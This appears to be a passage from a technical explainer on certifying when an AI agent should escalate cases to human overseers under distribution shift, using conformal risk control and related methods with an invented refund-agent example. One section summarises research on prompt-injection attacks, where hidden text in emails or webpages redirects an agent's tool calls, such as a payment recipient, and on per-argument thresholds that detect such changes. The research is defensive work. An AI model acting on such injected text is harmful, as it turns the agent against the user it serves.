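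The labeled source cases may also be a biased sample. A lender learns whether a loan was repaid only if it approved the loan, and a shop may know the correct decision only for the requests its staff investigated. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both problems at once. They divide the weight above by the chance that a source case with those features received a label. This works if, among cases with the same recorded features, the labeled ones are representative of the unlabeled ones.

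Ulichney and Coston tested their estimator on intensive-care records from US hospitals, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true error. At three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the source hospital, the estimator was less biased than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. In further simulations, they let the outcome for a given input change between source and target, and every method became more biased.

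### Reweighting under label shift

Under label shift, only the mix of correct answers changes, so the weights depend on the answer:

target error rate = average over source cases of [P_target(y) / P_source(y)] × error

The retailer doesn't know how common each answer is at the new shop, but Lipton and colleagues show how to work this out from the agent's decisions. Suppose the past requests break down as follows.

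| Past requests (invented data) | Should be approved | Should be refused |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 800 | 200 |
| Agent refuses | 80 (10%) | 160 (80%) |
| Errors in band A | 10 | 0 |
| Errors in band B | 10 | 15 |

Under label shift, the agent will still refuse 10% of the requests that should be approved and 80% of those that shouldn't. Let π be the share of requests at the new shop that should be refused. If the agent proposes to refuse 520 of the 1,000 new requests, then 0.10 × (1 − π) + 0.80 × π = 0.52, and π is 60%, up from 20%. Each past request that should have been refused gets a weight of 3, and each of the others gets 0.5. Bands A and B then contain 55 weighted errors, which gives a selective risk of 10.0%.

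This is almost exactly world 2, with band B right only 80% of the time, but no refund rule has changed. Instead, requests that should be refused have become more common, and the agent handles them badly in band B.

With more than two possible answers, the same method needs one equation per answer. Lipton and colleagues require that the source data include every answer that occurs in the target, and that the equations have a unique solution. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) states the second condition in terms of the inputs. It treats the target inputs as a mixture of the patterns typical of each answer, and requires that no pattern be a combination of the others. For example, if the agent refused 24% of both kinds of request, π could not be estimated from its refusals.

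The two assumptions give selective risks of 5.6% and 10.0% from the same data. Garg and colleagues describe a similar conflict with two overlapping bell curves of inputs, one for each answer. When the target contains the curves in different proportions from the source, the change could be covariate shift or label shift, and the two formulas give different error rates. The rates differ for almost every classifier, though the paper says they differ for all of them. If the source has equal numbers from each curve, a cut-off exactly halfway between the curves has the same error rate under both assumptions, while any other cut-off has two different rates.

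### What can be tested without labels

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that designers cannot verify either assumption without target labels. They can check parts of both.

- **Overlap.** The retailer can look for groups of new requests that have few or no counterparts in the source data. For those groups, covariate shift gives no usable estimate.
- **A unique solution.** The source labels show whether the agent's decisions differ enough between answers for the label shift equations to work.
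- **The fit of label shift.** Lipton and colleagues suggest comparing the reweighted source inputs with the target inputs. If they differ by more than sampling error, label shift is wrong.

In the invented data, 20, 50, 70 and 60 past requests in bands A to D should have been refused. Counting each of these three times and each of the other past requests half a time gives 300, 250, 250 and 200, exactly the counts at the new shop. These counts are consistent with label shift, but world 1 would produce them too. If the new shop had instead sent 350 requests in band B and 150 in band C, the retailer could have rejected label shift.

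The central assumption of covariate shift is that the answer for a given input stays the same, and no test of this exists without labels from the place of use. Where source and target inputs overlap, the assumption is compatible with any mix of target inputs. Ulichney and Coston also class it as not directly testable, along with their assumption about which source cases received labels. An approach called testable learning gives guarantees when the data pass a suitable test, but only for restricted problems.

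### The unseen overseer

The overseer's error rate raises the same problem. Suppose the new shop's review team would get either 5% or 20% of band C requests wrong. The source labels, the new requests and the agent's scores are the same in both cases. If the agent is right on 76% of band C, those requests should go to the team only if its error rate is below 11.5%. The right threshold therefore depends on the team's error rate, which the retailer can't learn from these data even if it knows the agent's accuracy exactly.

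The team's record on ordinary requests would help only if reviewers behave the same way when an agent escalates a case to them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this in a wildlife conservation task. Both telling people that the AI had deferred to them and showing them its prediction changed their accuracy.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found a similar problem among clinicians. Withholding doubtful AI predictions partly offset the harm from inaccurate ones, but clinicians missed more diagnoses and undertreated more patients than without any AI. The paper attributes this to how the clinicians reacted, not to which predictions the AI withheld. They may have read a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Clinicians who had experience with AI did not show this effect. The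 AI in this study withheld some predictions about a patient while showing others, so a refund reviewer who receives a whole case is less likely to make that mistake.

The retailer can also fill this gap by assuming that reviewers' error rate on each kind of escalated case is the same at both shops. It can then measure the rate at the old shop and apply it to the new one. At 12%, reviewers would make 54 wrong decisions on the 450 escalated requests. The heavier workload is one reason to doubt that the rate would stay at 12%.

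### Escalating everything

A threshold that escalates every case rules out agent errors without any target labels. The retailer would then pay for 1,000 reviews per 1,000 requests, and any remaining errors would be the overseer's. Han and colleagues point out that listing every possible answer is trivially safe in the same way.

A less extreme threshold also guarantees a limit on the joint error rate, which cannot exceed the share of cases the agent handles. If the agent handles only the 3% of requests with the highest scores, at most 3% of all requests can end in a silent failure, even if it gets them all wrong. The retailer can check that share on unlabelled requests, allowing for sampling error. But selective risk could still be as high as 100%, and the agent would save the team only 30 reviews in every 1,000.

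## Certifying the threshold on existing labelled data

If future requests resemble the retailer's 1,000 labelled ones, it can certify a threshold without having to escalate almost everything. That assumption is fair as long as the agent stays at the old shop.

### One threshold, fixed in advance

Suppose the retailer takes its threshold from the cost rule before looking at any labels, and then counts 35 errors in the 750 handled cases. If the requests are independent draws from one distribution, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The exact upper limit, or Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate r that solves:

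P(35 or fewer errors in 750 cases, if the error rate is r) = 0.05

The solution is 6.1%. If the true selective risk were higher, a sample with so few errors would occur less than 5% of the time. The retailer can therefore certify with 95% confidence that selective risk is at most 6.1%. This confidence level means that the procedure would produce a limit below the true rate for at most one sample in 20.

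The retailer wanted to certify an error rate of at most 5%. If the measured rate stayed at 4.7%, it would need about 12,000 handled cases, 16 times as many as it has. Bands with lower error rates need far fewer. With no errors, 59 handled cases are enough to certify 5%, and 299 are enough for 1%.

The same formula works for the joint error rate, with all 1,000 requests as the sample. With 35 errors, the limit is 4.6%, so the retailer can already certify a joint error rate below 5%.

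### A threshold picked from several

This bound holds for a single threshold that the retailer chose without using the labels. If the retailer tries many thresholds and keeps the most convenient one that passes, it may pick one that passed by chance. If 20 thresholds all had a true selective risk just over the limit, and each were tested on its own independent sample, the chance that at least one would pass a 95% test would be 64%. In practice, the thresholds share most of their cases, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

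*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a set of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the designer starts from the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit. The p-value is the chance of seeing no more errors than were observed if the rate were exactly at the limit. The designer keeps the thresholds with small enough p-values, using a rule that holds the chance of keeping any threshold whose error rate is above the limit to at most δ, here 5%. The simplest such rule is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates, so with four candidates each has to pass at 98.75% confidence.

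| Agent handles (invented data) | Errors | Measured selective risk | Upper limit, one threshold | Upper limit, picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 in 500 | 2.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| A and B | 35 in 750 | 4.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| A, B and C | 71 in 900 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 10.1% |
| All cases | 120 in 1,000 | 12.0% | 13.8% | 14.5% |

Only the first row passes a 5% limit. If several had passed, the retailer could have chosen among them by any criterion, including cost, without a further correction.

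Bonferroni becomes needlessly strict when there are many candidates. In an image-classification test, Angelopoulos and colleagues tried 1,001 thresholds with 5,000 labelled images, a 15% limit and 90% confidence. Bonferroni would have required a p-value below 0.0001 from each threshold. In their alternative, fixed sequence testing, the designer orders the thresholds before looking at the labels, usually from strictest to most permissive, then tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. In the refund example, "A only" passes with a p-value of 0.0005, and testing stops at "A and B", which fails with 0.38. The limit for band A is then the uncorrected 3.4%.

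The strictest thresholds handle the fewest cases, so when they are tested first, one of them can fail for lack of data and end the sequence before a better threshold is tested. Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped thresholds that handled fewer than 25 of the labelled images.

A certificate can also cost money. At the old shop, having the agent handle only band A would cost the retailer an extra 50 units per 1,000 requests and would replace a probable 4.7% with a certified limit below 5%.

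### Conformal risk control

A second method controls an average instead of testing each threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give every case a loss that can't exceed some maximum B. For the joint error rate, the loss is 1 if the agent handles the case and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. Given n labelled cases and a limit α, the designer picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

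[n / (n + 1)] × average loss + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

For the refund agent, the left side is one more than the number of errors in the cases it handles, divided by 1,001. That gives 3.6% for bands A and B together and 7.2% for A, B and C. With a 5% limit on the joint error rate, the agent handles A and B, and the retailer does not need to correct for comparing several thresholds.

The extra 1 stands for the next request, whose correct decision nobody knows yet. If the retailer could set the threshold using all 1,001 requests, including the next one, their average loss would be at most α. The next request is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss would also be at most α. Since the retailer doesn't have the next request's label, it assumes the worst case, in which the agent handles that request and gets it wrong. This assumption can only raise the threshold, which can only lower the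 loss.

The last step works because the joint error rate is monotone, meaning here that it never rises when the threshold does.

The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration samples, which is weaker than 95% confidence about the sample the retailer has. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a medical image model misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each using 1,000 labelled images for calibration, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it must have exceeded 10% on many splits. A retailer that wants confidence about its own sample should use the binomial limit of 4.6% if it fixed the threshold in advance.

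### Why selective risk needs a different method

Selective risk isn't monotone, because the threshold changes both the number of errors and the number of handled cases. Limiting the joint error rate also limits selective risk, but more loosely. A 5% joint limit allows a selective risk of up to 6.7% if the agent handles 75% of requests, and up to 9.1% if it handles 55%, as it would at the new shop.

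The designer can write a 5% limit on selective risk as a loss, but raising the threshold can then increase that loss. Each handled error counts as +0.95, each correct handled decision as −0.05 and each escalated case as 0, so the average is zero or less exactly when selective risk is at most 5%. The loss can increase because escalating a correct decision changes its loss from −0.05 to 0. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotone losses, the expected loss under their procedure can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, B.

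Their repair replaces each case's loss with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. For selective risk, this removes all credit for correct decisions, because each would count as 0 at a threshold strict enough to escalate it, and leaves only the +0.95 for each error. The formula could then never meet a limit of zero, so the agent would escalate everything.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a milder one that applies the same step to the average loss instead of to each case. The milder repair would let the refund agent handle bands A and B, but Angelopoulos and colleagues proved its guarantee only as the sample size grows to infinity. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. Monotone losses make the procedure stable, meaning roughly that leaving out one case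 does not make the result worse, and stability then gives the guarantee. Other losses can therefore have guarantees too if someone shows stability directly. For a plain limit on selective risk, Learn then Test is simpler because it tests each threshold separately and doesn't need a monotone loss.

### When the certificate lapses

Conformal guarantees require the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. The next case may therefore differ from the calibration cases only by chance. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution, as Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. The binomial bound and Learn then Test assume the stronger condition.

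The new shop fails even the weaker condition. Band A holds 30% of the new shop's requests but 50% of the old shop's, a gap of about nine standard errors. The retailer therefore knows, without labelling any new requests, that its certificates no longer hold. Changing the model or its prompt after calibration could also invalidate them, because the old scores and errors would belong to a different agent. Methods that update the threshold from feedback after launch can adapt to such changes, but they have no feedback to use before launch.

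A lapsed certificate may still be true. In world 1, where the agent is as accurate in each band as before, the joint error rate falls from 3.5% to 3.1% at the new shop because the agent handles fewer requests. The 5% joint limit therefore holds, even though selective risk rises from 4.7% to 5.6%. In world 2, the joint error rate is 5.6%, which exceeds the limit.

One response is to widen the limit enough to cover the worst case. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, give the standard result for a loss between 0 and 1 and a fixed threshold:

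expected loss on target data ≤ α + total variation distance

The shares of the four bands differ between the shops by 20, 0, 10 and 10 points, and half the total is 20 points. The distance between the shops' distributions of requests and correct decisions is at least that large, and the retailer would need labels to know how much larger. Adding this distance raises the retailer's 5% limit to at least 25%. At 25%, the agent could be wrong on 45% of the requests it handles, so the limit doesn't help the retailer decide whether to launch.

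### Weighted conformal prediction

A more specific assumption about the shift gives a tighter limit. Under covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues weight each calibration case by P_target(x) / P_source(x), as in the earlier reweighting. They call this weight the likelihood ratio, though it is also known as the density ratio and written w(x). Their method, weighted conformal prediction, produces a range or set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability.

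Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, aiming for ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% coverage on similar data. When they resampled the test data to create a covariate shift, coverage fell to 82.2%, and weighting brought it back to 90.8%. They knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves. Weighting also made coverage vary more from one trial to the next, because unequal weights leave fewer cases that effectively count.

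Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to any monotone loss. The designer picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

[sum of w(xᵢ) × lossᵢ + w(x) × B] / [sum of w(xᵢ) + w(x)] ≤ α

Here x is the incoming case and the sums run over the calibration cases. With bands as inputs, the weights are 0.6, 1, 1.67 and 2, and bands A and B again contain 31 weighted errors. For an incoming request in band D, which has the largest weight, the left side is 33/1,002, or 3.3%. This is below a 5% joint limit, so the agent may handle bands A and B. The 1,000 weighted requests carry about as much information as 802 unweighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size.

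This calculation certifies the threshold only if two conditions hold. First, the weights must be known, but the retailer has only estimated them from 1,000 requests at each shop. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio from unlabelled target data but leave the full study of estimated weights to later research. Second, the agent's accuracy in each band must be the same at both shops, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

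Assuming label shift changes the certificate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, handles label shift with the same strategy, using weights that depend on the correct answer. If requests that should be refused have become three times as common, as in the earlier label shift example, bands A and B together contain 55 weighted errors in 1,000. This joint rate of 5.5% exceeds the limit, so the agent may handle only band A.

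Band A is also the safer choice because, when the agent handles a single band, its selective risk is the error rate in that band. If that rate is the same at both shops, the binomial limit of 3.4% carries over without any weights. But choosing band A leaves 700 of every 1,000 requests at the new shop to be reviewed.

### Certificates for robots and tool-using agents

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, an early agent with a conformal guarantee. A language model proposes several next steps for a robot, labels them as multiple-choice options and assigns each a confidence. If the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, the model might list the plastic one and the metal one. KnowNo keeps every option whose confidence is above a calibrated cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot acts; otherwise it asks a person to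 choose.

The labels were the correct options in 400 calibration scenarios, drawn from the same distribution as those the robot would face. The robot completes at least the promised share of tasks, with 99% confidence over the choice of those 400 scenarios. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest confidence given to a correct step. Using whole sequences matters because the steps of one task are not independent, since a robot's early actions affect what it sees later.

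KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. Its guarantee covers only new scenarios from the same distribution and assumes that the person always picks the right option when it is on the list. The guarantee would fail if an overseer got 12% of escalated cases wrong, even without a distribution shift.

#### Whole runs as the unit

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies conformal risk control to complete runs of an agent that retrieves documents and calls tools. It scores the risk of each step, combines the scores into one for the run, and labels the run as failed if any step failed an audit. A refund agent could reach the right decision after reading the wrong customer's order, and a score based only on the final answer might miss the mistake.

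The method controls the joint rate, the share of all runs that the agent completes alone and that contain a failure. The target was 8%. In the most realistic test, an automated agent answered questions from public text passages, and known answers and automatic checks supplied the labels. Opoku and Banahene then made retrieval harder and added more tasks that needed tools. The joint rate reached 35.5% with a threshold based on the final answer and 22.9% with a fixed threshold on whole runs. It was 5.5% with the full method, which also gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current one.

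It met its target for the joint rate by intervening in 86.4% of runs. The agent completed only 13.6% alone, and about 40% of those contained a failure, a selective risk that few people would accept.

The exact guarantee did not hold after the shift. To account for a shift, the theorem adds a term for the distance between old and new runs, multiplied by a constant that the designer has to estimate. In a separate check of this term, the median margin was 67.5 points, while the measured joint rate was 0.3% with interventions in 97.7% of runs. Adding the margin to the target gives a limit above 75%. Opoku and Banahene sensibly present the margin as a warning that calibration support is weak.

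#### A threshold for each kind of argument

Some arguments in a tool call can do much more harm than others. Rahman and colleagues studied attacks in which hidden text in an email or webpage is meant to change what an agent does, such as where it sends a payment. They gave each kind of argument its own threshold and limit. An argument counted as violated if untrusted text had changed it against the user's intent. The labels came from recorded runs of six language models on two attack benchmarks.

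A single limit on the violation rate across all arguments can hide the worst failures. Targets, such as recipients and accounts, made up about 12% of arguments, so a 1% overall limit could allow violations in roughly 8% of targets. On one benchmark, a method with a 10% overall limit had a violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target.

Certifying a separate limit for each kind of case requires enough labels of that kind. The smallest limit that conformal risk control can certify from n cases is 1/(n + 1). Rahman and colleagues had 145 to 531 targets per model, enough to certify a limit of 1%. But they had at most 22 credentials, such as passwords, in any calibration set, so they had to pool credentials with other high-risk arguments. The certificate therefore holds for the pool as a whole, not for credentials alone.

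They then froze the thresholds and changed the conditions, with a 2% limit on violated targets.

- **New models and attacks.** The separate thresholds met the limit in all eight conditions, in each of 20 random splits. A single conformal threshold met it 57.5% of the time. Separate thresholds set without conformal calibration did just as well as those with it, so the robustness came from separating the arguments.
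- **Unseen tools.** The separate conformal thresholds met the limit in all 24 combinations of model and new tool set, with a worst rate of 1.5%. Without conformal calibration, separate thresholds met it in 19.
- **Gradual drift.** As Rahman and colleagues added noise to the detector, separate thresholds without conformal calibration broke the limit once the total variation distance passed about 0.41. Repeated recalibration kept violations between 0.1% and 0.5%, but it needs new labels.

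These results are encouraging for a launch without target labels, but they are measurements and don't extend the certificate. Rahman and colleagues use the word "certificate" only when the calibration and test data are exchangeable or after recalibrating on labelled target data. Rejecting every flagged call also reduced the share of tasks agents completed from 35.1% with no defence to 9.9%. The researchers estimated both figures from recorded runs, without letting the agents try another approach after a rejection.

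#### Certified selective risk under shift

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the retailer's problem. It certifies limits on selective risk for small language models that choose from a list of options, using Learn then Test with the exact binomial bound at 90% confidence. The calibration labels come from four familiar tasks and from two others, science questions and emotion recognition, that stand in for an unknown shift. The paper then tests the thresholds in nine shifted settings, such as new subject areas, changed class frequencies and reworded options. With three training runs per model, that makes 27 tests.

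| Rule, with a 10% limit on selective risk | Qwen3-0.6B: tests over the limit | Qwen3-0.6B: cases answered | Qwen3-4B: tests over the limit | Qwen3-4B: cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, certified on all labels together | 15 | 43.4% | 5 | 55.5% |
| Learned risk score, certified on all labels together | 5 | 37.9% | 3 | 55.8% |
| Learned risk score, stricter of the familiar-task and stand-in thresholds | 3 | 35.0% | 2 | 52.0% |
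| Conformal prediction sets | 14 | 53.6% | 9 | 73.8% |

At 90% confidence, valid certificates would fail in at most about 3 of 27 tests on average. The learned score came close to that, but the same procedure failed 15 times on the smaller model when it used the highest option probability as the score. The quality of the score therefore mattered a great deal under shift, although the theorem covers any score when the data are exchangeable. The prediction sets did badly partly because they guarantee that the set contains the right option, which does not ensure that most answered cases are right.

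The stricter-threshold rule had the fewest failures, and the retailer could copy it if a third shop had labelled requests. But Saeed and colleagues found the rule only after seeing the results, and they say it needs confirmation. They also say no guarantee is possible for an unseen shift.

With a 5% limit, the full system recorded no failures on either model because it answered none of the shifted cases on the smaller model and only 1.4% on the larger one. Each threshold was certified on between 60 and 350 answered calibration cases, so it could pass only if its measured error rate was below about 2% to 3%.

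New labels did not always solve the problem. Saeed and colleagues retrained the models on new tasks and certified new thresholds, using 160 labelled cases for each task. On a task that involved recognising requests that no option covered, the smaller model answered 44.5% of cases with a selective risk of 4.5%. On financial news, it answered about five of 400 cases and got two of them wrong. On a banking task with 77 options, no threshold passed, so both models escalated every case.

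## Rehearsing the launch with a weakened agent and a stand-in overseer

Suppose the retailer has no requests from the new shop yet, labelled or not, and has never seen its review team take over from the agent. It can't reweight its old data, because the weights depend on the new shop's inputs. It can still rehearse the launch with the tasks it has by making them hard for the agent, using a stand-in for the overseer, and seeing which threshold works best.

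### The Yield and Request Control problem

Danesh and colleagues call the general problem Yield and Request Control (YRC). An agent and an overseer take turns controlling one body, such as a robot arm or a video-game character. At each step, a coordination policy determines which of them acts, so the agent can regain control after yielding it. The policy can use the current situation and the agent's internal computations, but not the overseer's. An escalation threshold is a simple policy of this kind.

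Before launch, the designer has only the agent and its training tasks. The target tasks are different, and the overseer is unavailable. Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call this setting YRC-0 in *YRC-Bench*, the journal version of the work.

Singi, He and colleagues (2023) solved part of the problem earlier in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to cross grid worlds without an overseer, and estimated both the total reward an agent could expect from each position and the variance of that reward. High variance means the agent could do very well or very badly from there, so it asks for help when the variance passes a threshold.

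In a grid where the agent saw only its surroundings, and with a budget of more than two and at most eight calls, this method beat agents that had trained with an overseer. In the simpler grids, training each of those agents took about 70,000 calls to the overseer. But Singi and colleagues tried many thresholds and plotted performance against the number of calls, whereas a designer has to pick one threshold before seeing that plot.

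### The price of a query

Danesh and colleagues charge for every step that the overseer takes:

reward for the step = task reward − α × overseer's average reward per step

The agent loses points only for steps the overseer takes, and the weight α, which runs from 0 to 1, sets how many. Suppose an overseer earns 10 points in a typical run of 50 steps, or 0.2 per step. If α is 0.5, the agent loses 0.1 points for each step the overseer takes, so an agent that hands over the whole run keeps about 5 points. If α is 1, it keeps about 0.

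Users differ in how heavily they would penalize a request for help, so Danesh and colleagues tested each policy at six values of α, from one sixth to 1, and scored it by the area under the curve of mean reward against α. This is a sensible way to compare methods for users in general. A retailer that knows a review costs 1 unit and an error costs 8 should compare policies at those costs instead, because the policy with the largest area may not be the best one for that retailer.

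### The simulated validator

Danesh and colleagues choose a policy without the overseer or the target tasks by replacing each part of the launch with something the designer already has.

| Part | At launch | In the rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Target tasks | Training tasks |
| Agent | Original agent | Weakened copy |
| Overseer | Expert in the target tasks | Original agent |

The original agent has mastered the training tasks, so it can stand in for the expert there. The weakened copy is trained by the same method, but less. Ideally, it does as badly on the training tasks as the original agent will do on the target tasks. For the robot tasks, Danesh and colleagues trained the weakened copies on 10 demonstrations instead of 100. For the games and grid worlds, they halved the length of training.

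The designer then chooses a threshold in four steps:

1. Run the weakened copy on the training tasks 64 times and record its confidence scores.
2. Take the lowest score, the highest score and the nine cut-offs that divide the scores into tenths as candidate thresholds.
3. Run the copy with each candidate, letting the original agent take over whenever the score is too low.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest mean reward.

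Suppose the retailer does this with its 1,000 past requests. In the invented data, the weakened copy gets 200 wrong, compared with 120 for the original agent. The last column shows the cost if the retailer uses the recorded correct decisions as the overseer's decisions instead.

| Share escalated (invented data) | Copy's errors on handled requests | Original agent's errors on escalated requests | Total cost, original agent as overseer | Total cost, overseer that never errs |
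|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 140 | 36 | 1,508 | 1,220 |
| 20% | 95 | 62 | 1,456 | 960 |
| 30% | 63 | 80 | 1,444 | 804 |
| 40% | 41 | 92 | 1,464 | 728 |
| 50% | 27 | 101 | 1,524 | 716 |
| 60% | 17 | 108 | 1,600 | 736 |

Escalating 30% of requests costs least when the original refund agent is the overseer, but the best share rises to 50% if the overseer never errs. The refund agent is a poor stand-in because it hasn't mastered the old shop's requests, and it gets 80 of the 300 escalated ones wrong. For one-off decisions like these, the recorded answers can be used instead. A game can reach positions that have no recorded answer because no earlier run reached them, so the stand-in there must be able to take over and keep playing.

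The rehearsal produces a cut-off score rather than a share of cases to escalate. If the cheapest cut-off for the copy is the lower edge of the original agent's band B, the original agent will escalate 25% of requests at the old shop and 45% at the new one, not 30%. The copy may also score equally hard cases differently from the original agent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that escalation behaviour varies substantially between language models, and the copy is a different model because it has had less training.

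### How well the validator did

Danesh and colleagues tested the approach in 3 grid worlds, 11 video games and 5 robot tasks. The target tasks were harder or less familiar versions of the training tasks. In one grid world, for example, the agent trained on a 5 × 5 grid and was tested on an 8 × 8 grid. The overseers were programs that had trained on the target tasks or, for the robots, followed hand-written rules. The researchers compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 policies.

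Methods that used the validator came first in 14 of the 19 environments, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because 13 of the 16 competing methods used it. The other three were fixed rules: always ask, never ask, or toss a coin at every step. Seven more methods, which had trained with the overseer on the target tasks, served as references. If all 16 competing methods had been equally likely to come first, the 13 would have won about 15 environments. In the other five environments, a fixed rule, which needs no rehearsal, did better than all 13.

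No method performed best in more than three environments, so the results don't show which confidence score a designer should use. Asking for help at random, with a probability the validator chose, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. A designer should therefore compare any threshold with random escalation. In the refund rehearsal, sending a random 30% of requests to the original agent would cost about 1,708 units, compared with 1,444 for sending the 30% with the lowest scores, so the score is useful there.

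A second experiment tested the validator more directly. For each environment, Danesh and colleagues took the best method that used the validator and chose its settings again, this time with the real overseer and target tasks. This "oracle" validator improved performance very little except in two games, bossfight and coinrun. In the other environments, the rehearsal had therefore chosen settings nearly as good as those the designer would have chosen with full information.

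That result also makes the validator look somewhat better than it is. The researchers picked each environment's method because it had done well on the target tasks after a rehearsal, so they were less likely to pick a method for which the rehearsal was badly misleading.

The candidate policies often limited performance more than the choice among them did. When Danesh and colleagues replaced these policies with neural networks that had trained on the target tasks with the overseer, performance rose substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. In a robot packing task, the weakest of these networks scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best threshold method. A rehearsal can find the best threshold for a given score, but even that threshold may perform poorly.

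### What the rehearsal assumes

To decide how much to weaken the copy, the designer needs to know the original agent's average performance on the target tasks. The retailer would need labelled requests from the new shop to measure that average. Assuming it is known is therefore a large assumption for the retailer, though Danesh and colleagues call it minimal and reasonable.

Even the agent's exact average accuracy at the new shop would not be enough to decide who should handle band B. In world 1, where the agent's accuracy in each band is unchanged, it would be right on 81% of all requests. In world 2, where its accuracy in band B falls to 80%, it would be right on 79%. A single weakened copy with 80% accuracy would closely match both averages, but band B should stay with the agent in world 1 and go to the overseer in world 2. A random audit of 100 requests couldn't distinguish the two worlds,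 because its estimate of the average would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way at 95% confidence.

The matching in the experiments was also loose. Danesh and colleagues aimed for equal performance but, to save computing time, accepted a weakened copy that earned up to five times the original agent's reward on the target tasks. The copy also had to earn no more than half the original's reward on the training tasks. If the agent would earn 2 points at launch and 20 in training, a copy that earned 10 would pass. Such a copy needs less help than the real agent will, so the rehearsal could lead to a threshold at which the agent escalates too rarely.

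In the first version of the paper, Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they could not meet even these limits. They add in a footnote that the validator performed poorly in many of the excluded environments because the simulated conditions were too different from the real ones. The 19 reported environments are therefore a favourable selection. A designer who doesn't know the agent's target performance can't tell whether a launch resembles the reported environments or the excluded ones.

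A weakened copy can also make different mistakes from the original agent. The copy makes mistakes because it has had too little training, and its confidence may well be low on the cases it hasn't learned. The original agent may fail because the new shop has a shorter return window, and approve late requests with high confidence. Training the copy less on the old rules would not reproduce that mistake.

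Picking the best candidate threshold doesn't certify it either. The chosen threshold had the highest reward in a limited number of runs, so its measured reward is probably somewhat too high. The retailer could use a proper test, such as Learn then Test, to certify an error rate for the weakened copy with its stand-in overseer on the old tasks. Extending that certificate to the launch would still require assuming that the rehearsal matches the launch.

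### Holding out a whole domain

The retailer can also rehearse with the original agent by setting aside one kind of case, choosing a threshold without those cases, and measuring what the threshold would have cost on them. The cases already have labels, so the retailer doesn't need to weaken the agent. Ideally, the agent's training data should also exclude that kind of case, so that the cases are new to the agent.

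Suppose the retailer holds out electronics. In the invented data, band B contains 150 past requests for other products, with 5 errors, and 100 for electronics, with 20 errors. Based on the other products alone, the retailer would let the agent handle band B, since the agent is right on 97% of those requests. On electronics, this would cost 160 units in errors, compared with 100 for reviewing the requests. The retailer would learn that band B may be unsafe for an unfamiliar type of product, even if the new shop doesn't sell electronics.

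The rule with the fewest failures in the SHIFT-JEV study worked similarly, taking one of its two thresholds from tasks that stood in for an unknown shift. In the river study, at ten stations other than its own, the classifier did far worse and the confidence rule escalated too few days. Holding out even one station would probably have exposed the problem.

The number of held-out shops limits what the retailer can conclude, however many requests each one contains. If a threshold met its limit at all 59 held-out shops, the retailer could say with 95% confidence that it would fail at fewer than 5% of similar shops. This holds only if the 59 shops are a random sample from the same population as the new one and each has enough labels to show whether the threshold failed. A retailer with three shops can find warning signs but can't estimate a failure rate with any precision.

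### Creating a shift on purpose

A designer who knows what may change can make that change in the old data. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in a grid world, one change at a time, and measures how often three kinds of learning agent succeed after each. The agent starts from a different side, the obstacles begin to move, the rewards change, or the agent's view shifts by one cell. The test has no overseer, but a designer could test an escalation threshold under the same changes.

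Synthetic shifts are especially useful for known rule changes, because the designer can work out the new labels. Suppose 40 of the agent's 490 correct decisions in band A were approvals of requests made between day 31 and day 60. Under a 30-day window, all 40 would be wrong, and the error rate in band A would rise from 2% to about 10%, so restricting the agent to band A would not bring selective risk below 5%. The retailer could learn, without any requests from the new shop, that it would have to give the agent the new rule before launch.

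It could also delete information from old requests, such as the purchase date, and check whether the agent's confidence falls. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents know when to ask for help in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Leading models scored 75% to 89% with full information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to notice that something was unclear or missing. An agent that does well on complete requests may therefore carry on when it should escalate. Elfeki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could improve this judgement.

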